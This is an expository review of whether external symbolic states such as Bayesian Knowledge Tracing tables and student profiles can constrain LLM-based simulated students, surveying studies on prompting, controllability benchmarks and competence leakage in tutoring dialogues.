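# Whether an External Symbolic State Can Constrain an LLM Agent

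## What a hybrid agent is and why its two halves can disagree

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers turn such models into agents by giving them tasks, such as writing and running code, holding a conversation, or choosing the next move in a plan. Some of these agents also have an explicit record, kept outside the model, of what the agent knows or believes. Their designers want this record to govern the model's behaviour, but it is uncertain whether it does. Most of the evidence comes from simulated students, programs that stand in for a learner so that teachers can practise teaching or researchers can try out a lesson. The model in such a program is very capable but has to behave like someone who is still learning.

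*BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated student that writes Python. One exercise is to write a program that slides a block down a ramp with friction. The ramp's angle is given in degrees, but the sine and cosine functions in Python's math library take radians, so the usual solution is to convert the angle with another function from the same library. The underlying model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved the exercise in all thirty runs when Wang and colleagues steered it by prompt alone. But BEAGLE also keeps a table with a probability for each skill. Every skill starts at 0.10, and anything under 0.3 counts as unknown. When the system blocks a skill, it adds a warning to the prompt telling the model that it has never heard of the concept and cannot use it.

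With the math library blocked, the agent made up its own trigonometry. It calculated the sine of an angle as the angle divided by 90, and the cosine as one minus that. For a 30-degree ramp, this gives a sine of 0.33 instead of 0.50, so the program runs but the block slides at the wrong rate. Wang and colleagues describe the agent as working in genuine ignorance. But both formulas are exactly right at 0 and 90 degrees, and a novice who didn't know the values of sine and cosine at those angles would be unlikely to choose them. Still, the restriction covered only the math library, not trigonometry itself, so the agent may have followed its table after all.

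An agent built like this is a *hybrid agent*, a language model (its *backbone*) combined with a separate, explicit state or controller meant to govern what the model does. The table is the *symbolic state*, a readable record kept outside the model. *Latent competence* is what the model can do when unconstrained, here the one-line conversion. *Adherence* is how closely the agent's behaviour follows the symbolic state. Education researchers call each separately tracked skill a *knowledge component*, and the number beside it is its *mastery probability*. A *profile* is the full set of these numbers for one simulated student, or a description in words that serves the same purpose. In agents that plan, the symbolic state is usually a *belief state*, which gives a probability for each condition the world might be in.

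The table holds numbers, while the model reads and writes text, so something has to convert the numbers into text. This conversion loses some of the state. BEAGLE, for example, labels mastery values of 0.31 and 0.69 both as "partial". The model's training also did not teach it to treat a table of this kind as binding.

Designers have tried four ways of linking the state to the model. They can write the state into the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. They can put a controller around the model, which is ordinary program code that decides what kind of step comes next and what information the model receives. Much of BEAGLE works this way. They can use a sampler to draw "right" or "wrong" from the state's probabilities and leave the model to put the result into words, as with the stochastic student knowledge graph. Or they can change the model itself, by retraining its weights or by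 shifting the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.

### Bayesian Knowledge Tracing

BEAGLE's table uses Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT), a method that revises a mastery probability after each right or wrong answer. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) credits BKT to the psychologists Albert Corbett and John Anderson and gives the usual date, 1994. But Corbett and Anderson had already described the model in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (1992), as part of a program that taught Lisp and other programming languages. They called the method "knowledge tracing" and described its calculations as Bayesian. The full name came later, according to *pyBKT* (2021), which presents a software library for these models.

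BKT assumes that a student either has a skill or lacks it. Nobody can observe which. The tutoring program receives only a string of right and wrong answers, and it works backwards from them with four numbers:

- the *prior*, the probability that the student has the skill before the first exercise;
- the *learning* rate T, the probability that a student who lacks the skill acquires it at any one opportunity to practise;
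- the *slip* rate S, the probability of a wrong answer from a student who has the skill;
- the *guess* rate G, the probability of a right answer from a student who lacks it.

The original model has no forgetting. Later versions add a fifth number for it, as Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026) explain in *StanBKT*.

Write L for the current mastery probability, which begins at the prior. A student can get the next answer right by having the skill and not slipping, or by lacking it and guessing well, so the prediction is

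P(correct) = L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G

Once the answer is in, Bayes' theorem asks what share of that probability belongs to students who have the skill. After a right answer the revised mastery is

L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

and after a wrong one

L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

Last comes the learning step. The student has just practised, and may have picked the skill up in doing so:

L(next) = L′ + (1 − L′)T

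BEAGLE uses a prior of 0.10, a learning rate of 0.25, a slip rate of 0.05 and a guess rate of 0.20, which are standard values that Wang and colleagues did not tune to their exercises. The chance that the first answer is right is therefore 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.275. Students with the skill account for 0.095 of that 0.275, so if the answer is right, mastery rises to 0.095 / 0.275, or about 0.35. The learning step then adds a quarter of the remaining 0.65, which brings mastery to about 0.51. If the answer is wrong, mastery falls to 0.005 / 0.725, less than 0.01, and the learning step raises it to about 0.26.

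So a wrong answer has more than doubled the mastery probability. This is not an error, because the starting value was so low that the wrong answer could reduce it only slightly, and the model then applies a one-in-four chance that the student learned from the attempt. Wang and colleagues point out that if the student kept answering wrong, the probability would settle near 0.27. At that level, BKT still predicts a 40% chance that the next answer will be right, even though the student has answered every question wrong.

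With these slip and guess rates, the prediction formula simplifies to 0.20 + 0.75L, where L is the mastery probability. The expected success rate therefore always lies between 20% and 95%. Because mastery and performance are different quantities, anyone who checks an agent against its table has to say which of the two the behaviour should match. An agent that always fails at a mastery of 0.10 also departs from its state, since its expected success rate under BKT is 27.5%.

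Corbett and Anderson built all this to find out what real students knew and to choose their next exercise. In their study, 25 students worked through the opening part of a Lisp course, and the tutor kept setting extra exercises until the mastery probability for every rule was at least 0.95. Predicted and actual accuracy had a respectable correlation of 0.71 across the 203 steps of the required exercises. But students who had needed more exercises to reach the threshold still did worse on the quiz afterwards (a correlation of −0.44), although the tutor had brought them all to the same standard. One possible cause was that the tutor used the same parameters for every student. Pradhan and colleagues also mention that quite different parameter values can account for the same string of answers equally well. A mastery probability is therefore a rough estimate even for the people it was designed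 to measure.

In a hybrid agent the direction reverses, so the number comes first and the behaviour should follow from it. The formulas do not ensure this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that BKT does not keep the model from drawing on its latent knowledge, which is why they added the blocking instruction. BKT also does not specify *how* a student goes wrong. A mastery of 0.10 determines how often the ramp program should fail, but the language model has to produce the specific mistake.

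The reversal can make the table wrong if the system keeps updating it from the agent's own answers. Starting from 0.10, three right answers in a row raise mastery to about 0.98. If the backbone produced those answers from its latent competence, the table now records learning that never happened, and state and behaviour match again because the state has changed. BEAGLE guards against this for blocked skills by freezing their entries until a tutor gives a hint on the skill. After the hint, a single credited success raises the entry from 0.10 to 0.51, as in the calculation above.

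### The competence paradox

A language model playing a student who has never learned about radians can still convert an angle to radians. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call this the competence paradox, because the task demands partial knowledge from a system trained to be broadly capable, to correct itself and to help. They argue that such a model cannot "unknow" a solution method, and that expert habits keep shaping its reasoning even when it is told to act like a novice. *StudentSim* (2026), a paper on training simulated students, makes much the same point, that a model's habits of reasoning and helpfulness override any description of a weak student it is given.

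A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column will answer 25 to 52 − 37 and 45 to 81 − 46. A model playing this child may well answer 25 to the first problem, then solve the second correctly or get it wrong in an unrelated way. Yuan and colleagues describe such errors as superficial deviations from expert reasoning. A teacher who practised on them would be trying to diagnose a misconception that isn't there.

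As a remedy, they first define simulating a student as generating text within an explicit boundary on what that learner can draw on at a given moment. They then set three conditions for a valid simulation. First, it should apply an assigned misconception to every problem where the misconception matters. Second, its mistakes and explanations should follow from the stated boundary and stay the same when the problem is reworded or comes back many turns later. Third, outside the weak spots, it should perform at its assumed level, without using expert shortcuts or answering at random. The child above, for example, should still get 58 − 23 right, since no digit there needs borrowing. This last condition is important because any model will score badly if enough of its answers are random, so a low score alone doesn't show that a simulation is valid.

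Yuan and colleagues also want every developer to publish an Epistemic State Specification describing the knowledge, strategies, representations and resources the learner has at each moment, the sources of its systematic errors, and the rule, if any, by which the state changes. They grade these specifications on five levels.

| Level | What the developer has specified |
| --- | --- |
| E0 | Nothing definite |
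| E1 | A fixed boundary on knowledge or skills, with no learning |
| E2 | A state that changes with some outside signal, such as a mastery variable, but no model of misconceptions |
| E3 | Explicit, stable misconceptions or faulty procedures that cause the errors |
| E4 | A state and rules of change fitted to data from human learners |

A reporting card turns the levels into checks. At E1, the developer has to name what the student cannot do and identify the part of the system that enforces the limit. At E2, the developer must show that different values of the state lead to different behaviour, which is very close to requiring adherence. However, one example is enough to meet this requirement, which is a low standard for a claim about control.

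The ladder is not quite consistent either. A system may claim a level only if it also meets the criteria of all the levels below. Yuan and colleagues place Generative Students, a simulator that answers multiple-choice questions from lists of mastered, unknown and confused concepts, at E3. But E2 requires a rule for updating those lists, and their account of the simulator mentions no such rule. The ladder measures both how well the errors are structured and whether the state changes, and a system can have either without the other. An agent that runs on BKT alone sits at E2 and has a changing state but no representation of misconceptions.

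Yuan and colleagues recommend a hybrid agent for simulations that run over many lessons because it makes faults easier to locate. If a simulated student relies on prompting alone, the cause of a wrong behavior could be anywhere. If it also has an explicit state and a rule for updating it, a developer can check whether the fault is in the state, the rule, or the interface between the state and the model. Their paper is theoretical, and they ran no experiments. They acknowledge that the proposal assumes developers can enforce limits on knowledge through system design, which is the assumption in doubt here.

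In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) later tested a version of the specification that consisted only of prompt text. They had Qwen3.5-397B answer exam questions as real students whose results they held, with or without written limits on knowledge, depth of reasoning, uncertainty and errors. On the science section of Brazil's national secondary-school exam, the real students averaged 39% and the simulated ones about 82%. When real and simulated scores were each sorted from lowest to highest and paired in that order, the written limits reduced the average gap only slightly, from 0.432 to 0.426.

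On a set of third-grade mathematics questions from China, however, the role-played pupils did worse than the real ones, averaging about 50% against 83%. A capable model therefore seems to play nearly every student at the same level, which depends on the model and the wording of the prompt and may be above or below the real student's level.

Jiang and colleagues also answer the claim that models cannot unknow things, by no longer requiring them to. Their system infers the learner's state on each question, turns that state into explicit limits by a fixed rule, and has the model predict in the third person what the learner will do next. Knowing the right answer then helps the model judge where the learner will depart from it. The simulated scores averaged 38% on the Brazilian exam and 83% on the Chinese questions, almost the same as the real averages. Access to the students' past results does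 not explain the gain, since a rival method that received the same summary of each student but kept role-play did little better than plain role-play on the Brazilian exam. The spread of scores was harder to reproduce than the average, and the gap between the sorted scores on that exam was still 0.169. But if the task makes use of the model's latent competence, the inability to remove it may be less of an obstacle than Yuan and colleagues suppose.

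### What simulated students can and cannot test

When an agent fails to act on its symbolic state, usually either the state did not influence the model or the model was unable to do what the state required. A planning program that makes a poor move despite an accurate belief state could have failed for either reason. Simulated students remove most of this ambiguity, because the experimenter writes the profile beforehand and so knows how the agent should behave, and that behaviour requires less ability than the backbone has. If the agent solves a problem that a student with its profile could not solve, its failure to follow the profile cannot be due to a lack of ability.

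In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) rely on this. Their simulated primary-school pupils each have a written profile of knowledge, reasoning and misconceptions, and human annotators marked where a pupil's words violated it. Xu and colleagues call it *competence leakage* when a pupil shows knowledge or reasoning beyond the profile. A correct answer can be a leak, and so can a remark in which the pupil recognises a misconception it is supposed to hold. Such a remark is often better evidence than a score. One right answer at a mastery of 0.10 might be a lucky guess, which BKT allows for, but a clear explanation of *why* the answer is right is much less likely to be luck.

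A simulated student could follow its table perfectly and still be unrealistic, because the table might not resemble any real child. Researchers have been lax about checking this. Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues cite an earlier review of simulated learners, covering 2010 to 2019, in which almost half the studies included no formal validation.

A wrong answer does not show that the model lacks the knowledge either, because it may have worked out the right answer and then written something else. This is acceptable if the model only needs to play a plausible pupil for teacher training, but it is a serious problem if the goal is to make knowledge inaccessible to the model, which could use that knowledge the next time it fails to follow the instruction.

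The largest limit of experiments on simulated students is that they show how firmly a state can hold a model below its ability, but not how much a state can help a model that is already using its full ability. A simulated student is meant to perform worse than its backbone can, so it doesn't matter that following the state lowers performance. A planning agent keeps a belief state in order to perform better. If that state is wrong, an agent that follows it faithfully will choose worse than one that ignores it.

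## Describing the state in the prompt

The simplest of the four ways to link a symbolic state to a language model is to describe the state in the prompt. The model then chooses an answer, and no other program checks it against the state. Adherence therefore depends on the model both understanding the description and acting on it. When an answer is better than the state should allow, it is rarely clear from the answer which of the two failed.

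### From a single number to a list of skills

The shortest description of a student's state is a single number. Benedetto and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a skill level from 1 to 5 and asked it to pick the answer that a student at that level would choose. At the highest level it got 90% right, compared with 92% when the prompt mentioned no level. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an early sign that prompting pushes every student towards the model's own ceiling, though the best student ought to be close to that ceiling anyway. Trivial rewording of the prompt also changed the results. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4, a stronger model, did worse than GPT-3.5 on a score for how steadily accuracy rises with the assigned level, 0.74 against 0.86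 on a set of science questions. Benedetto and colleagues called this the "curse of hyperaccuracy".

Test designers use a more precise number, an ability value on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A student at −1.5 is weaker than about 93% of the others. Language models make little use of this value. Zhou and colleagues report that when Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) put such values in the prompt, a measure of agreement between the assigned ability and the ability the models showed was between 0.02 and 0.04. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody trained the models to interpret this scale.

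Some designers therefore convert the numbers into categories first. *Agent4Edu* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates a real learner's ability, success rate and range of topics practised, sorts each figure into one of a few tiers, and puts the tiers in the prompt. This makes the state easier for the model to use, but the prompt no longer distinguishes learners whose figures fall in the same tiers, as with BEAGLE's "partial" label.

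A persona describes a type of student in a sentence or two. It can be as vague as "a below-average student" or name a school grade. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reviews earlier work in which grade-level prompts changed models' scores, but some models scored no higher when assigned higher grades, and the most capable models were the least able to answer below their own level. Official achievement levels seem to work better. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models play pupils at the four levels of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US school survey, in the proportions found among real pupils. Zhou and colleagues report that the resulting ranking of mathematics questions by difficulty correlated at 0.75 to 0.82 with the real one. But this result pools many simulated pupils, so it doesn't show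 that any one of them stayed at its assigned level.

A skill list is the kind of prompt description most like the tables that hybrid agents keep. Generative Students, a simulator by Lu and Wang (2024), prompts the model with such a list. The model answered 85.2% of questions correctly when the profile listed the skill as mastered, and 11.0% when it listed the student as confused about it. This difference was large for a model of that time and matched the profile, and it remains one of the better results for prompting.

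Finally, the prompt can contain worked examples, either invented or taken from a real student's past answers. *Simulating Student Interactions for Virtual Pretesting with In-Context Learning* (2026) tested past answers and found that not every model could use them. Combining several models' simulations helped, but agreement with real students remained limited.

### Seven prompts on the same algebra questions

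An and colleagues compared most of these forms directly, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They took 379 multiple-choice algebra questions from the question bank for the SAT, the US college entrance test, and set two aside as worked examples, which left 377. They also wrote five student profiles. Three describe students whose ability is the same across all topics (near-expert, average and struggling). The fourth student lacks the basics, and the fifth knows the basics but not the advanced topics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

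| What the prompt contained | Near-expert | Average | Struggling | Weak basics | Weak advanced topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No student description | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Persona | 100 | 99.7 | 96.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Persona and step-by-step reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Persona and two worked examples | 100 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Level from 1 to 5 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 89.7 | – | – |
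| Skill list, model plays the student | 100 | 99.7 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Skill list, model predicts the student | 100 | 89.4 | 86.5 | 91.2 | 97.6 |

The struggling persona has low mastery of most algebra concepts, yet the model missed only 12 of the 377 questions when playing it. A student choosing at random among the four options would miss about 283. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the 12 errors disappeared, probably because the model solved each problem as it worked through the steps and then reported the solution.

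The numbered level, Benedetto and colleagues' original prompt, lowered the struggling student's score more than the persona did, but it cannot describe an uneven profile, so An and colleagues used it only for the first three students. They also tried the persona on two other small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Their scores varied even less between profiles, staying between 99.2% and 99.7%.

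The state had little influence on how many questions the model missed, and even less on which ones. The skill list for the student with weak basics marks linear equations in one variable as "not learned" and the other four skills as "shaky". A model that followed this list would make clearly more errors on linear equations. But the model's error rate on them was 0.3 percentage points lower than on the other skills when it played the student, and only 1 point higher when it predicted the student's answers. For the student with weak advanced topics, the differences were in the expected direction, but only 1 and 3 points.

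An and colleagues conclude that prompting cannot hold a capable model below its own ability, but their experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. Their skill list was a plain table with five broad entries, whereas Lu and Wang's original prompts included worked examples for every knowledge component. An and colleagues had no work by real students, so the two examples in their persona prompt came from their own simulator, which draws right and wrong answers from the mastery probabilities. Of the six prompts that describe a student, they tried only the plain persona on more than one model. The experiment does show that a short description of a weak student, of the kind many developers would write first, has almost no effect on current models.

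Other tests gave similar results. *Can Large Language Models Emulate Human Performance on Educational Assessments?* compares GPT-4o and GPT-5 with real fourth-graders on an international mathematics test, using several prompts, and finds that the simulated scores are too high and too close together. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) used 489 questions to place eleven models on the same ability scale as real US pupils. Zhou and colleagues report that strong models reached the 95th to 99th percentile on some combinations of subject and grade, so a pupil simulated by such a model starts at that level before any description takes effect.

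### Predicting a student instead of playing one

The last two rows of the table use the same list, questions and model. In one, the model speaks as the student, and in the other, it plays a teacher who predicts the student's answers. This change alone increased the struggling student's errors from 12 to 51.

This fits Jiang and colleagues' argument that a model can use its knowledge to make a prediction instead of having to suppress it. One of their questions asks for the average speed of someone who walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. The whole trip takes 50 minutes, so the average speed is 12. A common mistake is to average the two speeds and answer 12.5. To predict that mistake, a model has to know how to calculate the average properly and see where a particular pupil will go wrong. In their system, the model predicted the mistake and answered 12.5, while three prompts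 that asked it to play the pupil all produced 12. The real pupil also got the question wrong, but the data don't include the answer they gave.

But asking for a prediction is not enough, as the 86.5% in the table suggests. Jiang and colleagues removed the step in which their system works out the learner's state for each question, along with the limits derived from it, but kept the third-person profile. On the Brazilian science exam, the simulated average, which had almost matched the real one, rose to 80%. A general description of a weak student, even in the third person, doesn't specify which questions the student will miss, and the model seems to predict few misses. The improvement came mainly from having the model make a specific prediction before it wrote the answer.

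### Controllability as a separate measure

Benchmarks normally reward correct answers, so they don't measure whether a model can give wrong answers on request. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein, 2026) therefore treats *controllability*, how closely a model's behaviour matches a chosen profile, as a measure separate from accuracy.

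They also distinguish forgetting a skill from forgetting a fact. A fact has a clear boundary, since a model's output either names Paris as the capital of France or doesn't. A skill such as solving linear equations covers many different problems, and a student who is weak at it may still solve some of them. Skills also share steps, so suppressing fractions could damage decimals. A test of skill forgetting therefore has to cover many questions and include the skills the student should keep.

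Their profiles are strings of ones and zeros, one for each skill, with 1 for retained and 0 for forgotten. Four fourth-grade skills give sixteen possible profiles and three fifth-grade skills give eight. Apartsin and colleagues tested all 24 on Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, with 100 multiple-choice mathematics questions for each grade and every question assigned to a single skill. Their main measure is the root mean squared error between the profile and the accuracy on each skill:

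RMSE = √[ (1/K) Σ (kᵢ − aᵢ)² ]

Here K is the number of skills, kᵢ is the 1 or 0 assigned to skill i, and aᵢ is the share of questions on that skill that the model answered correctly. A perfect match gives 0. A model that scored 50% on every skill would get 0.5 regardless of the profile. A model that ignored the profile and answered everything correctly would average about 0.67 over the sixteen fourth-grade profiles.

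One version of the prompt told the model to answer correctly on retained skills and make consistent mistakes on missing ones. A second showed examples of both kinds of answer, and a third combined the two. Instructions or examples alone left an error between 0.46 and 0.59, hardly better than ignoring the profile. Combining them reduced the error to 0.08 for the fourth grade and 0.12 for the fifth. Apartsin and colleagues suggest that the instructions define the behaviour and the examples illustrate it. This doesn't really explain why telling the model to make mistakes did so little by itself.

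The error also varied widely around its average of 0.08. In one of the paper's examples, Claude was told to keep the first and last of the four skills and scored 85% and 79% on them. Even if it had missed every question on the other two, as instructed, the error for that profile would be 0.13. GPT-4o still answered 38% of the fourth-grade fraction questions correctly when its profile listed fractions as forgotten, and most skills were harder to suppress in DeepSeek than in Claude. Control therefore varied with the model and the skill, and a model's strength in mathematics did not predict it.

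Claude had the lowest scores on forgotten skills, including 0% on fourth-grade fractions, which counts as perfect control by the paper's measure. But a child who can't do fractions and guesses among four options will get about a quarter of them right. To miss every question, a model almost certainly has to recognise the correct option and avoid it. A misconception could also push a child's score below chance by making one wrong option attractive, but these profiles contain none. The measure therefore gives a better score to a model that uses its knowledge to fail than to one that behaves like a pupil without the skill.

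Still, the experiment shows that prompts can selectively lower some models' performance. With explicit instructions and examples, these models did far worse on the chosen skills but kept most of the others. It is unknown whether this carries over to questions that need several skills. A conversation also requires controlling more than which option the model chooses. Xu and colleagues note that a pupil can also leak by learning from the tutor when its profile is supposed to stay fixed.

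### When a skill list works

Zhou and colleagues obtained good results with a skill list and no examples. They used a well-known dataset of 536 middle-school pupils' answers to 15 fraction-subtraction questions. Solving these takes up to five skills, such as borrowing from the whole number or simplifying the result. Each skill can be present or absent, which gives 32 profiles. The prompt contained one sentence per skill, saying what the pupil either could do reliably or could not do.

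They compared the average score of the simulated pupils under each profile with the score expected of real pupils with the same skills, calculated from a statistical model fitted to the real answers. Across eight model configurations, the two scores correlated at 0.92 to 0.98. The profiles also made the answers more varied. Without them, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different answer sheets for 536 pupils, almost two thirds of whom got every answer right. With randomly assigned profiles, it produced 133 different sheets, while the real pupils produced 267.

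The difference from An and colleagues' result may come from the skills themselves. "Linear functions" is a whole topic, so knowing that a student hasn't learned it is little help in predicting what the student would write. "Cannot borrow from the whole number" identifies a step, and implies that the pupil will fail 4⅓ − 2⅔ but may well manage 5⅔ − 2⅓, which needs no borrowing. The test was also designed to measure these five skills, so the list comes close to specifying which questions to miss. Each simulated pupil answered all fifteen questions in a single response, which allowed the model to arrange right and wrong answers over the whole sheet.

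Even here, the models reproduced the order of the profiles much more accurately than their expected scores. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4 questions above the expected result, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning on scored 2.8 above, and Mistral Small 3.2 scored 4.2 below. Mistral's correlation was still 0.96, since a correlation can be high even when the scores are far off. Qwen 3.5 27B reached only the average human level when the profile gave it every skill.

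These errors suggest that more capable models aren't always worse at playing weak students. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the strongest models in the test and followed the profiles best, perhaps because working out what a pupil without a certain skill would do is difficult. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 3.0 Flash matched the real spread of ability better, while DeepSeek V3.2 moved from about the right level to well above it. Reasoning can help a model both apply a profile and solve the problem. All of this evidence comes from one short and much-studied test, so it isn't clear how far the method extends to subjects that don't divide so neatly into steps.

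### Profiles built from past work

In *Embracing Imperfection*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the most elaborate case for prompting. They collected 50 Python exercises from each of 100 students, all completed within a week so that the students' knowledge would not change much. They used 40 of each student's exercises as past work and the other 10 as the test. Ten annotators described how the student approached each exercise.

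The system first reads the student's past work and builds a knowledge graph, a network of concepts linked by relations such as "prerequisite of". For every exercise, it marks each concept "Good" or "Bad", depending on whether the student made a mistake involving it. It then uses the marks to describe in words how well the student knows each concept. Given a new exercise, it selects the five most relevant concepts and the past exercise that shares the most of them. The model uses these to predict whether the student will succeed and what mistakes to expect, and then writes the student's program. It revises the program up to three times, trying two versions each time, and keeps the version that it rates closest to the prediction.

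This is still prompting, since every step calls the same unmodified model and no outside rule determines the answer. But the model has to make a specific prediction before it writes, as in Jiang and colleagues' system.

With GPT-4o, the system predicted correctly in 94% of cases whether the student would solve the exercise, compared with 47% for the best alternative without the graph. When Wu and colleagues kept the individual marks but left out the summaries, accuracy fell to 66%, so organising the state helped. Performance also improved steadily as they increased the number of past exercises from 10 to 40.

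The other three models gained much less. Accuracy rose from 43% to 61% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 61% to 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 54% to 56% for GPT-3.5. These figures come from 15 students with 10 exercises each, so the last gain amounts to about three exercises out of 150. The baselines are also weak. Every GPT-4o prompt without the graph was right less than half the time, while always naming the more common outcome would be right at least half the time. The doubling from 47% to 94% is therefore partly due to a very low starting point. Even so, 94% is remarkably high, because students also make careless slips, which Wu and colleagues admit their method may not predict.

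It is also unclear whether GPT-4o did better because it built a more accurate graph, followed its graph more closely, or both, since each model built and used its own. An experiment on adherence would give all four models the same graph, change one concept from "Good" to "Bad", and check whether the right exercises then fail. The main experiments instead remove parts of the system or vary the amount of past work, which shows that the graph is useful but not that it controls the model.

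The 94% also applies to the prediction, not the program written afterwards. Another language model rated each program's similarity to the real student's solution from 1 to 5. GPT-4o averaged 3.50 with the graph and step-by-step prompting, and 3.65 when it also revised its work. Human raters saw little improvement from revision, giving the two versions 3.70 and 3.75. When the prediction was poor, revision sometimes made the program less like the student's, because the model was trying to match the wrong description.

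Weaker students' programs were the hardest to reproduce. A strong student's program is usually correct, and the model can write a correct program without using the graph. To reproduce a weak student's program, the model has to make a particular mistake, which it can identify only from the graph and the student's past work.

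## How competence comes through in conversation

In a conversation, a simulated pupil has to keep to its profile over dozens of replies while a teacher asks about its reasoning. Xu and colleagues studied how simulated primary-school pupils fail to do this, using 130 transcripts of their conversations with teachers, which contain 3,339 pupil replies. The teachers were practising how to draw out a child's thinking, so a pupil that suddenly understood everything would defeat the purpose of the exercise.

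Each transcript features one of three pupils. Cecilia, in first grade, adds by drawing circles and counting on from whichever number comes first. Raphael, in third grade, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, so he gets 351 for 325 − 74. Caleb, in fifth grade, identifies a white powder by comparing five properties with a table of known substances, and doesn't realise that fewer tests might be enough. OpenAI's GPT-4o played Cecilia, and its later model GPT-5.3-chat played the other two. The profiles also limit what a pupil may learn. If a teacher explains borrowing, Raphael can follow the directions for the moment, but he must return to his own method on the next problem.

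### Kinds of leakage

Xu and colleagues also call competence leakage *over-competence* and distinguish two kinds. In *knowledge leakage*, the pupil bypasses its misconception or uses a method it shouldn't have. When one teacher asked Raphael how many apples he would have if the teacher took 30 from 325, he gave the correct answer, 295, but his own method gives 315. In *metacognition leakage*, the pupil recognises an error that it should be unable to see, or learns when its profile should stay fixed. When a teacher offered a hint, Raphael replied that he had gone wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger each time, which gave away the diagnosis the teacher was there to practise making.

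Pupils can also show less ability than their profiles specify. When asked to subtract 70 from 120, Raphael once said he didn't know, although his method gives 150.

Knowledge leakage accounted for 67% of the violations in the subtraction task, 55% in the science task and 37% in the adding task. Metacognition leakage accounted for 12%, 11% and 8%. Xu and colleagues conclude that over-competence predominates in all three tasks, but in the adding task the two kinds together account for less than half of Cecilia's violations. They also caution that they did not control what the teachers asked. Metacognition leakage may be rarer only because the teachers asked few questions that could elicit it.

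None of these figures measure how often simulated pupils leak, because Xu and colleagues kept only transcripts in which human annotators had found a violation. ETS, the US testing organisation whose earlier research produced the transcripts, published a better guide in 2026. In its study, 28 educators each talked to Neil, a simulated third-grader who thinks that a larger denominator makes a larger fraction. The researchers analysed every conversation and found that 93.3% of Neil's replies fitted his profile. At that rate, if violations occurred independently, about three in four conversations of 20 replies would contain at least one.

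### Replaying the moments before a leak

To find out what the conversation contributes, Xu and colleagues went back to known cases of over-competence in the subtraction and science tasks. They kept the pupil's profile and the teacher's question just before the leak, and varied what else the model received:

- **Single question.** The model received no earlier conversation. If the question made no sense alone, another model reworded it or added the minimum of context.
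- **History in the system prompt.** The earlier conversation appeared as text in the standing instructions, after the profile.
- **Original flow.** The model received the same conversation as a sequence of separate messages, as if it had written the pupil's replies itself.
- **Regenerated flow.** The model wrote its own replies from the beginning, while another model adjusted the teacher's lines where they no longer made sense.

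They ran each case three times on GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.3-chat, GPT-5.5 with reasoning off, and GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort. Four language models then judged whether each new reply violated the profile, and people decided the cases where fewer than three agreed. The table shows the share of replies that violated the profile for GPT-5.3-chat, the model that had produced the original leaks.

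| What the model received | Subtraction | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single question | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| History in the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| Original flow | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| Regenerated flow | 70.0% | 33.3% |

The single question produced the fewest violations in four of the five configurations. A developer who tests a simulated pupil only with isolated questions could therefore underestimate how many violations it will produce with a teacher.

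But the way Xu and colleagues chose the cases probably exaggerates the effect. Every leak first occurred in a conversation, so replaying that conversation also restores whatever helped cause the leak, and asking the question alone removes it. If they had started from leaks on isolated questions, adding a conversation might have made some of them disappear. The replayed histories also often contain earlier mistakes, since the subtraction transcripts average about five violations each. A model given "its own" earlier replies that break the profile may keep breaking it. *SPASM* (2026), a paper on simulated dialogue, proposes a similar feedback loop for two models in conversation, in which small lapses from a role grow over successive turns.

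In the regenerated flow, which is closest to real use, the increase over the single question is only 8 points in subtraction and 12 in science. Based on the percentages, there could be as few as 20 subtraction cases and 17 science cases, and the increases would then be five replies in subtraction and six in science.

More capable models generally violated the profile less often, but more reasoning did not have the same effect. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 did slightly better on single questions but slightly worse whenever it was continuing a conversation. This resembles the algebra test in which step-by-step reasoning removed the few errors a persona had produced, although the differences here are small and the judging was imperfect. When people checked about 200 replies on which at least three judges had agreed, they accepted the majority verdict 81% of the time.

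Two studies of real tutoring chose their cases without regard to whether the model leaked competence. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had models write the next reply of real middle-school pupils discussing mathematics problems with a tutor. When the real pupil made an error, models given ordinary prompts reproduced it only 1% to 3% of the time. GPT-4.1 reproduced it only 19% of the time even when given a summary of the whole conversation that revealed the pupil's errors. Jiang and colleagues report that role-playing models made no error on 82% to 93% of the turns where real learners did. Their system, which predicts the learner's mistake before writing the reply, made an error on 52% of such turns in one set of conversations and 76% in another.

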